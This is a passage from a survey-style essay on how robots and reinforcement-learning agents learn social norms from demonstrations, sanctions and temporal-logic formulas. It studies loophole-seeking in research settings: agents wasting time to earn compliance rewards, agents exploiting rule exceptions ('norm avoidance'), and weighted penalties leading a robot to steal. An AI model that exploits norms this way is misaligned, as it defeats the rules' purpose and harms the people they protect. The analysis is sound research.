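The method is also slow. A run in CleaningWorld took about nine hours when scoring by actions and about five when scoring by states, even with only three identical demonstrations. The time for each step of the calculation grows with the square of the number of states, so an environment with ten times as many states would take roughly a hundred times as long.

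Longer rules are much harder to find. The norm about the patient's consent has 15 symbols, while no formula that the search returned in more than one run had over five. With three propositions and the algorithm's eight operators, 624 formulas consist of $G$ and four more symbols, and about 2.7 trillion consist of $G$ and fourteen more. Many of these are equivalent, but a search that tries 5,000 candidates would still be very unlikely to find the right one. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that nobody had solved the general problem of inferring logical norms efficiently.

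### Norms in an agent that has none

In the same 2018 paper, they tested norm inference on a demonstrator that followed no norm. The demonstrator moved on a grid of 16 squares, where a move went in the wrong direction 20% of the time. In each of 50 trials, every square got a random reward, and the demonstrator followed the best policy for those rewards in 30 trajectories of 30 steps. The learner had one proposition for each square. It inferred a set of norms, and a robot then followed each of them.

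In many cases the robot earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. This isn't very surprising, because the best policy for random rewards is usually to go to a good square and stay near it, and "always be in this square" describes that policy fairly well.

Kasenberg and colleagues see this as an argument for norm inference. They compare norm inference to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. They also present the choice of method as a wager, in which a designer who doesn't know what kind of demonstrator she has should bet on norm inference. If the demonstrator is maximizing rewards, IRL works well and norm inference works tolerably. If the demonstrator is following norms about the past, norm inference is the only one of the two methods that can represent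 those norms.

Treating regular behavior as evidence of a norm is reasonable for copying behavior, but much less so for learning which rules are moral. Suppose a man eats lunch on the same park bench every day because he likes the view. The learner infers "always eat on that bench" and stores it alongside "never steal." In Arnold and colleagues' hybrid system, norms come before rewards, so a habit mistaken for a norm would take priority over everything the robot's owner wants. IRL would correctly treat the man's liking for the bench as one consideration among others.

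The random agent causes a related problem. Constraint inference takes into account how hard each route is, so it can distinguish people who walk around a garden despite an easy path through it from people who are avoiding a bog. The random agent crosses half the time in both cases, so "never cross" gets the same score whether people stay out of the garden to respect its owner or to keep their feet dry.

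In the shop, this makes it very easy to find norms. If customers have four possible actions at each step and one of them is taking a broken umbrella that somebody left behind, a random agent takes it a quarter of the time. "Never take the broken umbrella" then scores exactly as well as "never steal the trinket," although nobody wants the umbrella. Comparing people with a random agent has the advantage that the learner doesn't need to know what people want, but the comparison can't distinguish avoiding something from having no interest in it.

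### Fewer candidates and noisier demonstrators

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, objected that Kasenberg and Scheutz's method was slow even with two states and two actions. They consider only rules that are settled within a fixed number of steps. For each rule, their method needs just two numbers, the share $a$ of the demonstrations that satisfy it and the probability $b$ that a random agent would. If $a$ is at least as large as $b$, the support that $N$ demonstrations give to the rule is roughly proportional to

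$$\exp\left(N\left[a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right]\right)$$

Suppose a random agent satisfies a rule 1% of the time. If five demonstrations all satisfy the rule, its support is $100^5$, or 10 billion. If one of the five breaks it, the support is still about 8 million. This tolerance for a violation is an improvement on Scobee and Sastry's method of inferring bans, which drops a ban as soon as one demonstrator breaks it.

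When every demonstration complies with the rule, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method is very similar to Scobee and Sastry's. Both prefer the strictest rule that fits the demonstrations, and they differ mainly in whether the learner knows what the demonstrators want. In an environment without chance events, the two formulas would rank rules the same way if every trajectory had the same reward.

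The researchers tested the method on a grid where a robot has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. The robot already knows this, but it doesn't know that if it gets wet, it has to dry itself on a brown tile before charging. In the scenario, a human operator conveys this rule with five demonstrations. The learner chose from 930 candidate rules, which the researchers had generated from a short list of patterns. It avoided checking most of them by working out which rules imply others, and it found the right rule in about 95 seconds.

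Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also show how a reward can go wrong in the simpler version of this task, without the water. The reward they learned by applying IRL to the demonstrations took the robot safely to a charging tile. When they removed one of the charging tiles, the same reward sent the robot through the lava. The rule "never touch lava" would still have applied. This is probably the clearest practical advantage of formulas in these papers, though a learner that stored the lava as a separate constraint would share it.

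### Forks before spoons

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) used motion capture to track six participants' wrists and the dishes as the participants set a dinner table 71 times. The participants had to avoid touching a centerpiece, put out whichever of eight items the meal required, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order.

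The learner considered only formulas that combine three patterns: something is always true, something happens eventually, and one thing happens before another. This reduces the search to choosing which items go into which pattern. Each extra requirement doubles the support that a compliant demonstration gives to the formula, so the learner prefers strict formulas. It tolerates some breaches, but a single breach cancels out about four compliant demonstrations.

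The method worked well overall. With one set of starting assumptions about how steps depend on each other, the correct formula was always among the learner's top five. But with another set, and all 71 demonstrations, its top formula included an extra rule that the fork must go on the table before the spoon. People had placed them in that order in 67 of the demonstrations, although nobody had asked them to and the reverse order would presumably have been acceptable.

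Putting the fork down first is therefore a habit, not a norm. More demonstrations wouldn't correct the mistake if people kept to the habit. But a person who reads "fork before spoon" in a list of rules can easily see the mistake and cross it out, whereas in a reward function it would be a few extra points attached to some of the states. Here the critics are right that formulas are easier to check and correct.

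Shah and colleagues also applied their method to 24 simulated air-combat exercises, using an expert's verdict on whether each mission had met its objectives. The method predicted these verdicts better than neural networks did. But its formula for "lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft" also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons. That isn't part of the objective, though the aircraft had usually done it in the successful missions. So even with labels for success and failure, a learner can still mistake something that usually accompanies success for a requirement.

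### Learning without examples of violations

Many methods for learning formulas need examples of violations as well as compliance, but honest customers in a shop provide only examples of compliance. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out that the problem is ill-posed with only positive examples, because the formula "true" fits all of them. They therefore look for a formula that allows as little as possible. Without a limit on length, this formula would forbid everything except the recorded trajectories, so they also set a maximum length. The learner must find a formula within that length that fits all the examples, and no other formula that meets these conditions may allow strictly less.

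The maximum length then determines how many norms the learner finds. $G\,\neg(a \vee b)$ forbids two acts with five symbols, and forbidding ten this way takes 21. If the customers have never done any of ten harmless things, and the designer allows more symbols than the real norms need, the learner has to use the spare symbols to forbid some of those things. Gold's result about learning languages from correct sentences also implies that a learner needs some assumption besides the examples. Here that assumption is the maximum length, which the designer chooses.

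Examples can also be mislabeled, such as when the robot mistakes a skilled thief for an honest customer. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) describes a method that tolerates such errors but needs both positive and negative examples.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, make up for the missing violations by assuming that the demonstrator completes the task nearly as efficiently as the rules allow. The learner proposes a formula and searches for a more efficient trajectory that satisfies it. If it finds one, the formula must be missing a rule, since otherwise the demonstrator would have taken the more efficient way. The learner adds that trajectory to its list of violations and proposes another formula.

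In one test, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. In one floor plan, this order was also the shortest route, so the learner didn't infer that the coffee machine had to come before the goal. It inferred this once it had also seen a floor plan in which the demonstrator doubled back to the coffee machine, although going to the goal first would have been shorter. The extra distance was evidence that the order was required. This reasoning, which constraint inference applies to places instead of the order of events, avoids mistaking a lack of interest for a norm.

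Chou and colleagues also taught a robot arm to fill a cup, pick it up and deliver it without tilting it, using two human demonstrations in virtual reality. The method found the right formula in three rounds of about 30 minutes each. It also ignored two irrelevant items, including a region that both demonstrations passed through.

People don't move perfectly, so Chou and colleagues allowed demonstrations to cost up to 70% more than necessary. A trajectory therefore counts as a violation only if its cost is less than $1/1.7$, or 59%, of the demonstrator's. The learner can't detect a norm by this comparison if breaking it would have cut the demonstrator's cost by less than 41%. Most people could save some money by shoplifting, but lying about their age usually makes almost no difference to their costs, so this comparison would usually fail to detect the norm against it.

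The table compares the methods that learn from behavior in a particular environment.

| Method | What the learner knows beforehand | Demonstrations | Source of the behavior | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | Effects of actions; propositions | 3 per environment | A planning program | About 9 hours for 77 states |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Effects of actions; 930 candidate rules | 5 | An imagined operator | 95 seconds |
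| Shah and colleagues | Propositions; three patterns of rule | 71 | Six people setting a table | 10 to 90 minutes in a simulated test |
| Chou and colleagues | Effects of actions; roughly what the demonstrator wants to minimize | 2 for the arm | People in virtual reality | About 90 minutes for the arm |

The faster methods save time mainly because their designers narrowed the choice of rules in advance, so their running times don't measure progress on the original problem. In *LTL Learning on GPUs* (2024), Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger report a learner that searches for formulas tens of times faster than earlier ones, but it needs examples of violations.

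All four methods also need someone to define the propositions, or at least to say how many there are, just as IRL needs features. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that a neural network might learn the propositions from raw sensor data, as some IRL methods learn features, but they warn that this could make the norms harder to understand.

### Several norms at once

Kasenberg and Scheutz's search returns a set of competing formulas, and the designer picks one. A shop has many norms at once, and they can conflict. To handle conflicts, Kasenberg outlines a method that gives each norm a weight and has the robot choose the policy with the lowest weighted total of violations. A companion method, inverse norm conflict resolution, learns the weights from recorded behavior. Given a list of norms, it adjusts their weights until a robot that follows them behaves as much like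 the demonstrator as possible.

This method estimates how much weight each norm carries, which people's behavior can sometimes reveal. For example, someone who has to break one of two promises shows which she takes more seriously. Somebody still has to supply the list of norms. In 2018 Kasenberg was still planning to combine the method with norm inference, so that a robot could learn the norms and their weights together.

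The weights also bring back the problem with penalties. Suppose a delivery robot has a norm against stealing with a weight of 5 and a norm against being late with a weight of 1. It has promised to bring someone a sandwich, but the shop is closed. The penalty for stealing a sandwich is 5. The penalty for being late for seven steps is $1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^6$, or about 5.2, so the robot steals the sandwich if it would otherwise be at least seven steps late. If the norm against stealing had a weight above 10, the robot would never steal to avoid being late, because the penalty for even endless lateness is only 10.

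Whether norms written as formulas act as side constraints therefore depends on how the robot combines them. With a weighted sum of violation penalties, breaking a norm is something to trade off, much as it is with a reward function.

### Candidates from language models

Language models could make the search for formulas much easier. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate English requirements into temporal logic and lets the user correct parts of the translation. Instead of mutating formulas at random, a learner could use a language model to suggest rules that might apply in a shop, then check each one against the records. The model would probably suggest "pay before you leave" first, and would be unlikely ever to suggest that forks have to come before spoons.

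This would replace trillions of candidates with perhaps a few dozen sensible ones, but it would change where the knowledge comes from. If the records contain no theft, no poisoning and nobody taking the broken umbrella, they fit a rule against each of these about equally well. The learner would accept the rules against theft and poisoning but never consider the one about the umbrella, and the difference would come from what people have written about theft and poisoning, not from what the customers did.

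## What a temporal-logic formula leaves out of a norm

Suppose the language model's first suggestion is right, so the robot has a formula for the shop's rule about paying. If a customer leaves with an unpaid trinket, the formula is false of her visit, but it can't express anything more. The norm still applies to her, because she shouldn't have left without paying and now ought to return the trinket or pay for it.

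*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) objects to representing norms in temporal logic because a system that has to satisfy a formula and doesn't is a contradiction, whereas people break obligations all the time without contradicting anything. Governatori takes norms to define which situations are legal, and he points out that the law often has a grade between legal and illegal, in which someone has broken a rule but has made up for it.

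### Damage and compensation

Customers must not damage the goods, and if they do, they must pay for them. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the duty to return a stolen trinket. Traffic rules contain such obligations too. In an example from AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), drivers must keep ten meters from the cars ahead and behind, and a driver who is followed too closely should slow down to leave more room in front.

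The most literal translation into LTL reads "forbidden" as "never happens." The second rule applies when damage is forbidden and happens anyway, which becomes

$$(G\,\neg\text{damage}) \wedge \text{damage}$$

The formula requires payment only if damage never happens and is also happening now. That condition can't be true, so the duty to pay never arises. Governatori found the same contradiction when he translated a privacy law into temporal logic.

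A more careful designer would leave out the word "forbidden" and write

$$G\,\neg\text{damage} \wedge G(\text{damage} \rightarrow F\,\text{pay})$$

If there is never any damage, there is never anything to pay for, so the second half of the formula is true whenever the first half is, and the whole formula means the same as $G\,\neg\text{damage}$. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identified this as a general problem with putting a duty and its contrary-to-duty obligation into one LTL formula. Once a robot has broken a vase, the formula is false whatever the robot does next, so a robot that only tries to make it true has no reason to pay. A search that prefers short formulas would also drop the duty to pay, because that duty adds symbols without changing the formula's meaning.

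Violation cost doesn't solve this as long as both rules are in the same formula. If the vase breaks at step 3, deleting that step makes the formula true whether or not the robot pays afterward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the cost is $0.9^3 = 0.729$ in both cases. Giving each rule its own violation cost does solve it:

| What the robot does | Cost for "never damage" | Cost for "if you damage, pay" | Total |
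|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks a vase at step 3, pays at step 5 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Breaks a vase at step 3, never pays | 0.729 | 0.729 | 1.458 |

The rule about paying is still too crude. It has no deadline, and a single payment covers all earlier damage. Because the rule applies to any damage, not only wrongful damage, a customer who smashes a vase she has already bought must pay for it again. Governatori makes the same point about data. A duty to destroy personal information should apply only to people who collected it illegally.

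Deontic logic has separate operators for "obligatory," "forbidden" and "permitted," so it can represent damage that is forbidden and happens anyway. After the vase breaks, the prohibition still holds and the duty to pay for it takes effect. But deontic logics also have trouble with such duties, and Governatori says that standard deontic logic runs into the same paradox as his LTL formulas.

### A privacy law in temporal logic

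Governatori's paradox concerns a fictional privacy act based on Australian law. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order, but destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the collection. Nobody may collect medical information without permission to collect personal information. A firm without a court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread. That excuses collecting the personal information, but the firm never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.

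His LTL formulas classify the firm as compliant. He wrote part of the rule about medical information as $G\,\neg\text{personal} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{medical}$, which means that if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information. The firm broke another rule by collecting personal information, so this formula no longer rules anything out.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) reply in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the translation is at fault, not the logic. Governatori had translated "permitted" as "will eventually happen," which is something quite different. They instead describe the conduct that the act allows, using three formulas that sort every possible course of events:

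| Grade | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | $G(\text{order} \vee (\neg\text{personal} \wedge \neg\text{medical}))$ |
| Weakly compliant | $F(\neg\text{order} \wedge \text{personal}) \wedge G((\neg\text{order} \wedge \text{personal}) \rightarrow F\,\text{destroyed}) \wedge G(\neg\text{order} \rightarrow \neg\text{medical})$ |
| Violation | $F(\neg\text{order} \wedge (\text{medical} \vee (\text{personal} \wedge \neg F\,\text{destroyed})))$ |

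The firm's conduct now counts as a violation. Governatori had already conceded that his paradox rules out only one way of using linear temporal logic (LTL), and that someone could always write formulas to fit the lawful courses of events. He thought this useless because people would first have to work out for themselves which courses are lawful.

The defense works for a robot that only has to obey the act, since it can plan with these formulas without the concept of permission. But the formulas no longer contain the link between personal and medical information. If parliament also let firms collect personal information with the person's consent, the act would let the same firms collect medical information too, while somebody would have to revise all three formulas by hand. A learner that infers formulas from conduct could at best recover the sorting, without the reasoning behind it.

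### Exceptions and conflicts

The formula for a general rule can include exceptions. For example, "never take the fire extinguisher without paying" becomes "never take it without paying unless there is a fire." Each further exception makes the formula longer and therefore harder for a search to find.

Conflicts are worse, because when two formulas can't both be true, a robot has no guidance about which to satisfy. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), by Kasenberg and Scheutz, has the robot obey as many important norms as it can, at the lowest violation cost. The robot still has reason to comply after an accidental breach. It behaved reasonably in all four test scenarios, which involved a vacuum cleaner. But adding up weighted costs can lead a robot to steal, as with the sandwich.

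Even so, explicit norms have an advantage over a learned policy when norms conflict. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent with explicit norms can justify its choice by citing the norms that conflicted, while an agent without them represents only the choice. For example, with explicit norms, a robot that had promised the last trinket to two customers could tell the one who didn't get it that it had broken its promise to her.

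Ranking the norms strictly would prevent the sandwich theft, but strict rankings cause other problems. Suppose a robot's top norm is not to bump into people and its second is to be on time. One corridor has a 1.0% risk of a collision and always makes the robot late, while another has a 1.1% risk and gets it there on time. Under a strict ranking, the robot always takes the first corridor. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, warn that in risky environments such an agent can end up ignoring its task and every norm but the top one. They let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one, so somebody has to decide what counts as slight.

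### Restraining bolts

Arnold and colleagues proposed using reward for the task and logic for the norms, and researchers have since built several systems of this kind. One is the restraining bolt, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent keeps the reward for its task, and the designer adds temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward for satisfying it. As in a reward machine, a finite automaton for each formula tracks the relevant history.

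Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewarding an agent for every step that complies with a norm can backfire. "If you are at a tree, don't take wood" is true at every step the agent spends away from trees, so the agent can earn rewards by wasting time. In their example, a merchant earns 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it delivers to market, plus $r$ for every compliant step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $r$ must be above 103 to make the merchant leave the wood alone, but below 60 to keep it from staying in a dangerous area for 15 steps just to collect $r$, so no value works.

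This calculation assumes that the merchant loses $r$ only at the step when it takes the wood. In LTL, though, one breach makes "never take wood" permanently false. If the merchant lost $r$ at every later step too, any value of $r$ between about 22 and 60 would work, but a merchant that had taken wood once would lose nothing more by taking it again. Neufeld and colleagues also saw agents get stuck in cycles in their experiments, so the incentive to waste time arises in practice too.

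The normative restraining bolt punishes breaches instead of rewarding compliance, and it resets the automaton after each breach so that it punishes later ones too. The idea of punishing breaches comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analyzed an obligation as something whose breach necessarily leads to a sanction.

The designer handles contrary-to-duty obligations with separate penalties. In one test, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over its goods when bandits attacked it there. When the map forced it through one dangerous area, it handed over the goods, then avoided a second dangerous area even though going through would have brought it more resources. For exceptions, the designer adds a bonus that cancels the penalty. The merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had no wood yet, so it took wood once.

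These penalties are single-step rewards defined over a state that includes the automata's memory. So a reward function can express a contrary-to-duty obligation if the designer gives each norm its own term and memory.

Neufeld and colleagues had found the penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) gives a method for calculating them. The method uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which keeps a separate score for each objective. Each norm is one objective and the task is another, and the designer ranks the norms. The algorithm computes the scores of every policy that could be best under some choice of penalties. It then picks the policy that violates the top norm least, using the lower norms in rank order to settle ties, and finds the smallest penalties that make this policy optimal.

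The paper proves two guarantees about optimal policies:

- If every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimizes the expected discounted number of breaches of every norm.
- If the norms conflict, a policy that is optimal under the calculated penalties respects the designer's ranking.

An agent that hasn't finished learning isn't guaranteed to minimize breaches of a norm. Even an agent that does minimize them may commit some. For example, a robot that minimizes thefts would steal a cable today if that prevented two thefts tomorrow.

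In one test, the merchant's most important norm was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, but it couldn't leave home without crossing one. With only the norm about danger, it circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed one dangerous area and avoided the next. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty. Even if an IRL algorithm recovered these penalties perfectly, ranking the norms by penalty would put avoiding danger above meeting the deadline.

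The designer can also switch a norm on or off without retraining the agent. But calculating the two penalties took about 2.5 hours for this small map, and in the worst case the number of policies to consider grows exponentially with the number of states. When Neufeld and colleagues applied restraining bolts to neural networks playing Pac-Man in 2026, they couldn't use the algorithm, so they searched for suitable penalties by testing samples, which doesn't provide the algorithm's guarantee.

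### Normative supervisors

In *Enforcing Ethical Goals over Reinforcement-Learning Policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) keep the norms outside the agent's reward. They add a supervisor, a program that checks a trained agent's actions against a list of norms while the agent acts. The program uses a defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. They designed the approach for changing values, apparent contradictions between requirements, and situations in which the agent can't comply.

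The same kind of supervisor can also train an agent. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the supervisor uses deontic logic to identify non-compliant actions, and a second reward function penalizes the agent for them. According to Neufeld and colleagues, training is slow because the supervisor has to run its reasoning at every step, and the method leaves out norms about time.

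In all these systems, a designer supplies the norms. The systems are therefore evidence that an agent can obey explicit norms while pursuing rewards, but not that it can learn those norms by watching people. Neufeld and colleagues explain that it is hard to gather enough demonstrations and to be sure that the demonstrations show ethical or legal behavior.

### Who chooses the propositions

A formula can refer only to facts for which someone has defined a proposition. If the shop robot's list contains "picked up," "paid" and "left" but not "damaged," no search will find the rule about paying for a broken vase. Similarly, in the bandit example, propositions about states alone couldn't exactly express the duty to hand over the goods, so Neufeld and colleagues allowed actions in their formulas too.

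Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a list of true propositions for every state would be "a strong assumption in many real-world problems." They suggest that another technique, such as detecting objects in images, could supply the list. Object detection would work for a proposition like "at a tree." It would be harder to use for "damaged," because a chip in a vase is damage only if it wasn't there before. A scratch that ruins one item may also not matter on another, so whoever defines "damaged" has already made part of the moral judgment.

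Kasenberg and colleagues reply that IRL depends on its designer in the same way. This is a fair defense of norm inference, but it weakens their objection that IRL can't work out which facts matter morally, since norm inference usually can't either.

### Following a rule and defeating its purpose

A shop may forbid customers to go behind the counter. If the cashier faints there, a customer who goes to help her breaks the rule as written but doesn't defeat its purpose. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm. They don't think data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning can capture it on their own. They propose combining learning from data with common-sense inference.

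An agent can follow a rule as written while defeating its purpose, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, more people adopted dogs, partly because dog owners were allowed to go outside. In one of Alcaraz's examples, Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defense. Since eating ghosts earns points, Pac-Man has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

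Alcaraz defines norm avoidance for an agent that acts against a norm while an exception applies. The agent has an excuse if something else caused the exception and it couldn't reach its goal by complying. It also has an excuse if it triggered the exception on a fully compliant path to a goal, and no compliant alternative would have left the norm in force. As printed, the definition requires both excuses. But Alcaraz accepts a car that drives around an obstacle on the pavement, and the car has only the first excuse, so either one must be enough.

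He compared an agent that only maximizes reward with three methods that pursue several aims in a strict order of priority. The first method minimizes violations, then minimizes acting against norms when the agent itself triggered the exception, and only then maximizes reward. The second also puts reaching goals and complying with norms ahead of reward. The third also excuses an agent that triggered an exception while pursuing a legitimate goal.

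| Situation | Correct behavior, according to Alcaraz | Which agents got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is, and there is no detour. | Use the pavement | None |
| The same, but there is a longer detour. | Take the detour | Reward only, simplest |
| An agent may buy power from the national grid only if it has used less than the ideal amount of shared power. | Use the ideal amount and don't buy | Reward only |
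| The same, but using less leaves power for the neighbors, which is also a goal. | Leave power for the neighbors, then buy | Reward only, simplest, intermediate |
| A tram may speed only if it is late, and waiting at a stop brings in more passengers. | Leave on time | Reward only |
| The same, but serving a busy stop is also a goal. | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Reward only |

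The most elaborate method got all six cases right, but Alcaraz built them by hand, with no chance events, to represent the situations his definition distinguishes. The methods also rely on the designer to list the legitimate goals. In both tram cases, the tram can pick up more passengers by waiting. Waiting is right in one and wrong in the other because the designer listed serving the busy stop as a goal only in the first.

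Alcaraz thinks that agents with written norms are more prone to norm avoidance than agents that learn from demonstrations, because good demonstrations shouldn't contain it. This favors learning from behavior, including by IRL, but only while the robot does what the demonstrators did. A learner that watched a street during lockdown could infer that people stay at home unless they are walking a dog. If it stored this as a formula, or as a penalty for being outside without a dog, a robot with a reason to go out would get a dog just to satisfy the rule.

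## Sanctions, instruction and reasons as further evidence

Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms: explicit instruction, patterns of behavior, the consequences of behavior, and other people's approval or disapproval. The robot that gets a dog so it can go outside learned its rule by watching people on the street. It might have done better if it had also seen the police send somebody home, read the government's notice, or asked a dog owner why she was out.

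The learning methods described so far rely mainly on patterns of behavior, although constraint inference also considers what people give up by complying. Malle and colleagues suggest also looking at who benefits. Everybody at an ice-cream stand would rather order at once, so waiting in line is a sacrifice that helps others, and it is probably a norm. Eating the ice cream is just something people want to do. The same test would help distinguish the garden from the bog, because walkers who stay off the garden benefit its owner, while those who stay out of the bog benefit no one else.

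### What a shout adds

A sanction is a visible penalty or expression of disapproval that follows a breach. If a customer steals a trinket and a bystander shouts at him, the robot learns that somebody objects to the act, which it could not learn from watching any number of purchases. Buying the ugliest trinket in the shop may be as rare as stealing one, but nobody shouts at the buyer. The bystander has nothing to gain, so her shout is also evidence that she demands honesty of other people, which is part of what makes honesty a norm and not a personal taste.

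Savarimuthu and colleagues build on this in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*. Their observer can recognize a sanction before it knows any of the norms. It records the events around each sanction and uses association rule mining, a technique for finding events that tend to occur together, to pick out sequences that might have prompted the sanctions. In the shop, "pick up, leave" would come before nearly every shout, while "pick up, pay, leave" would rarely do so. The same researchers have applied the approach to an obligation, tipping in a simulated restaurant, where the offense is something the customer fails to do.

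Learning norms from sanctions works best where people misbehave fairly often. Malle and colleagues point out that people express less disapproval in societies where most people comply, which are the societies where one would want to train a robot. Praise doesn't make up for this, because nobody gets praised for standing in line. If nobody ever poisons the coffee, nobody is ever sanctioned for it, so sanctions provide as little evidence of that norm as purchases do.

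### Combining purchases and shouts

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, combine evidence from compliance with evidence from sanctions. For each candidate norm $n$, their observer keeps the odds that the norm exists, compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. Each observation $D$ changes the odds by the rule

$$O(n \mid D) = O(n) \times \frac{p(D \mid n)}{p(D \mid \text{no norms})}$$

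The observer calculates this ratio separately for the path someone takes and for any sanctions that follow. It needs estimates of how often people notice a breach, how often those who notice it react, and how often people shout for other reasons, such as malice.

Suppose customers steal 12% of the time when there is no norm, as in the shop that catches half its thieves. If the norm exists, 90% of customers decide to comply and the rest behave as if there were no norm. Bystanders notice half of all breaches and shout at 40% of those they notice, and there is a 1% chance of an unrelated shout after any step. If these two causes of shouting are independent, the chance of a shout after a theft is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.99$, or about 0.21, with the norm and 0.01 without it.

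| What the robot observes | Factor from the customer's choice | Factor from the reaction | Change in the odds of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays, no shout | 1.12 | 1 | × 1.12 |
| Steals, someone shouts | 0.1 | 20.8 | × 2.08 |
| Steals, nobody shouts | 0.1 | 0.8 | × 0.08 |

A theft by itself is evidence against the norm, but a shout in response is stronger evidence for it. One theft that provokes a shout supports the norm about as much as six honest purchases, while one that provokes no reaction cancels the evidence from more than 20 honest purchases.

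Silence also helps the robot reject norms that don't exist. Every customer who pays and leaves breaks the candidate norm "never leave the shop", and each time nobody objects, the odds of that norm are multiplied by 0.8. After 20 departures without an objection, the odds are about 1% of what they were, even before counting the evidence from the customers' choice to leave. Similarly, if someone takes the broken umbrella and nobody objects, the robot has evidence that taking it is permitted, which it could never get from watching people ignore it.

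Cranefield and colleagues report that their observer can behave compliantly after relatively few observations and does better than earlier methods. The observer has to know, at least roughly, what plans people choose from, and the 12% in the example depends on that knowledge. It also considers one norm at a time and can't always tell norms apart. If a path forks and both branches lead to the goal, a ban on going left has the same effect as a duty to go right.

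### Assuming that people share the same norms

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) describe a learner that infers norms without relying on sanctions. The learner assumes that everyone else follows the same set of norms while pursuing their own interests. When several people with different interests all pass up something attractive, the learner attributes this to a norm. It updates its belief in each candidate norm much as Cranefield and colleagues' observer does.

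They tested this in a simulated orchard beside a river that gradually gets polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer started with 68 candidate norms and gave each a low initial probability. It watched and acted for 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn habits from sanctions by trial and error needed millions. By the end, the newcomer was at least 95% confident of 83% of the real norms on average. But only 32% of the norms it was confident of were real, so it learned roughly four real norms and nine others. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, 6% of the norms it learned were real.

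Some of these mistakes are harmless, because the learner accepted several versions of the same rule with different thresholds. Others are more serious. The learner concluded that agents may not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the cleaners kept cleaning it. It also failed to learn a real norm with confidence. The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner, but he had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to do so and often failed, and the learner ended up only about 40% confident that the duty existed.

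A newcomer that obeys every norm it suspects will never find out which ones don't exist. In another experiment, three learners who started without any norms came to share some by watching and imitating each other, and many of these norms served no function. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out deliberately because a designer can build a machine that is motivated to comply. They suggest that sanctions would provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive for following it.

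Their agents also show how a learned norm can work inside a reward function. Each agent subtracts a penalty for breaking a norm, multiplied by its confidence that the norm exists. If the penalty is 100 and the agent is 30% confident, it will break the norm for any gain above 30. The learner in the orchard avoids this trade-off by treating a norm as binding once its confidence passes a threshold. It learns what the norm is from behavior, but the designer decides how much the norm counts.

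### NormGym

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether current AI models can learn norms from sanctions. They invented 50 arbitrary norms so that no model could already know them from its training data. The norms belong to four families:

- Access norms limit where people may go, such as a ban on leaving through the left door.
- Procedure norms govern how or when people may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
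- Coordination norms prescribe the shape of a line at a counter, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms distribute shared things, for example by letting each social group sit in only one part of the room.

The model controls a newcomer in a small simulated café with six to ten agents. The newcomer has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Breaking the norm is always physically possible, but the offender loses 20 points, while each completed goal earns 10. A red X, visible to everyone, marks the offender for one step. One of the other agents doesn't know the norm, so there are breaches to observe. At every step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is.

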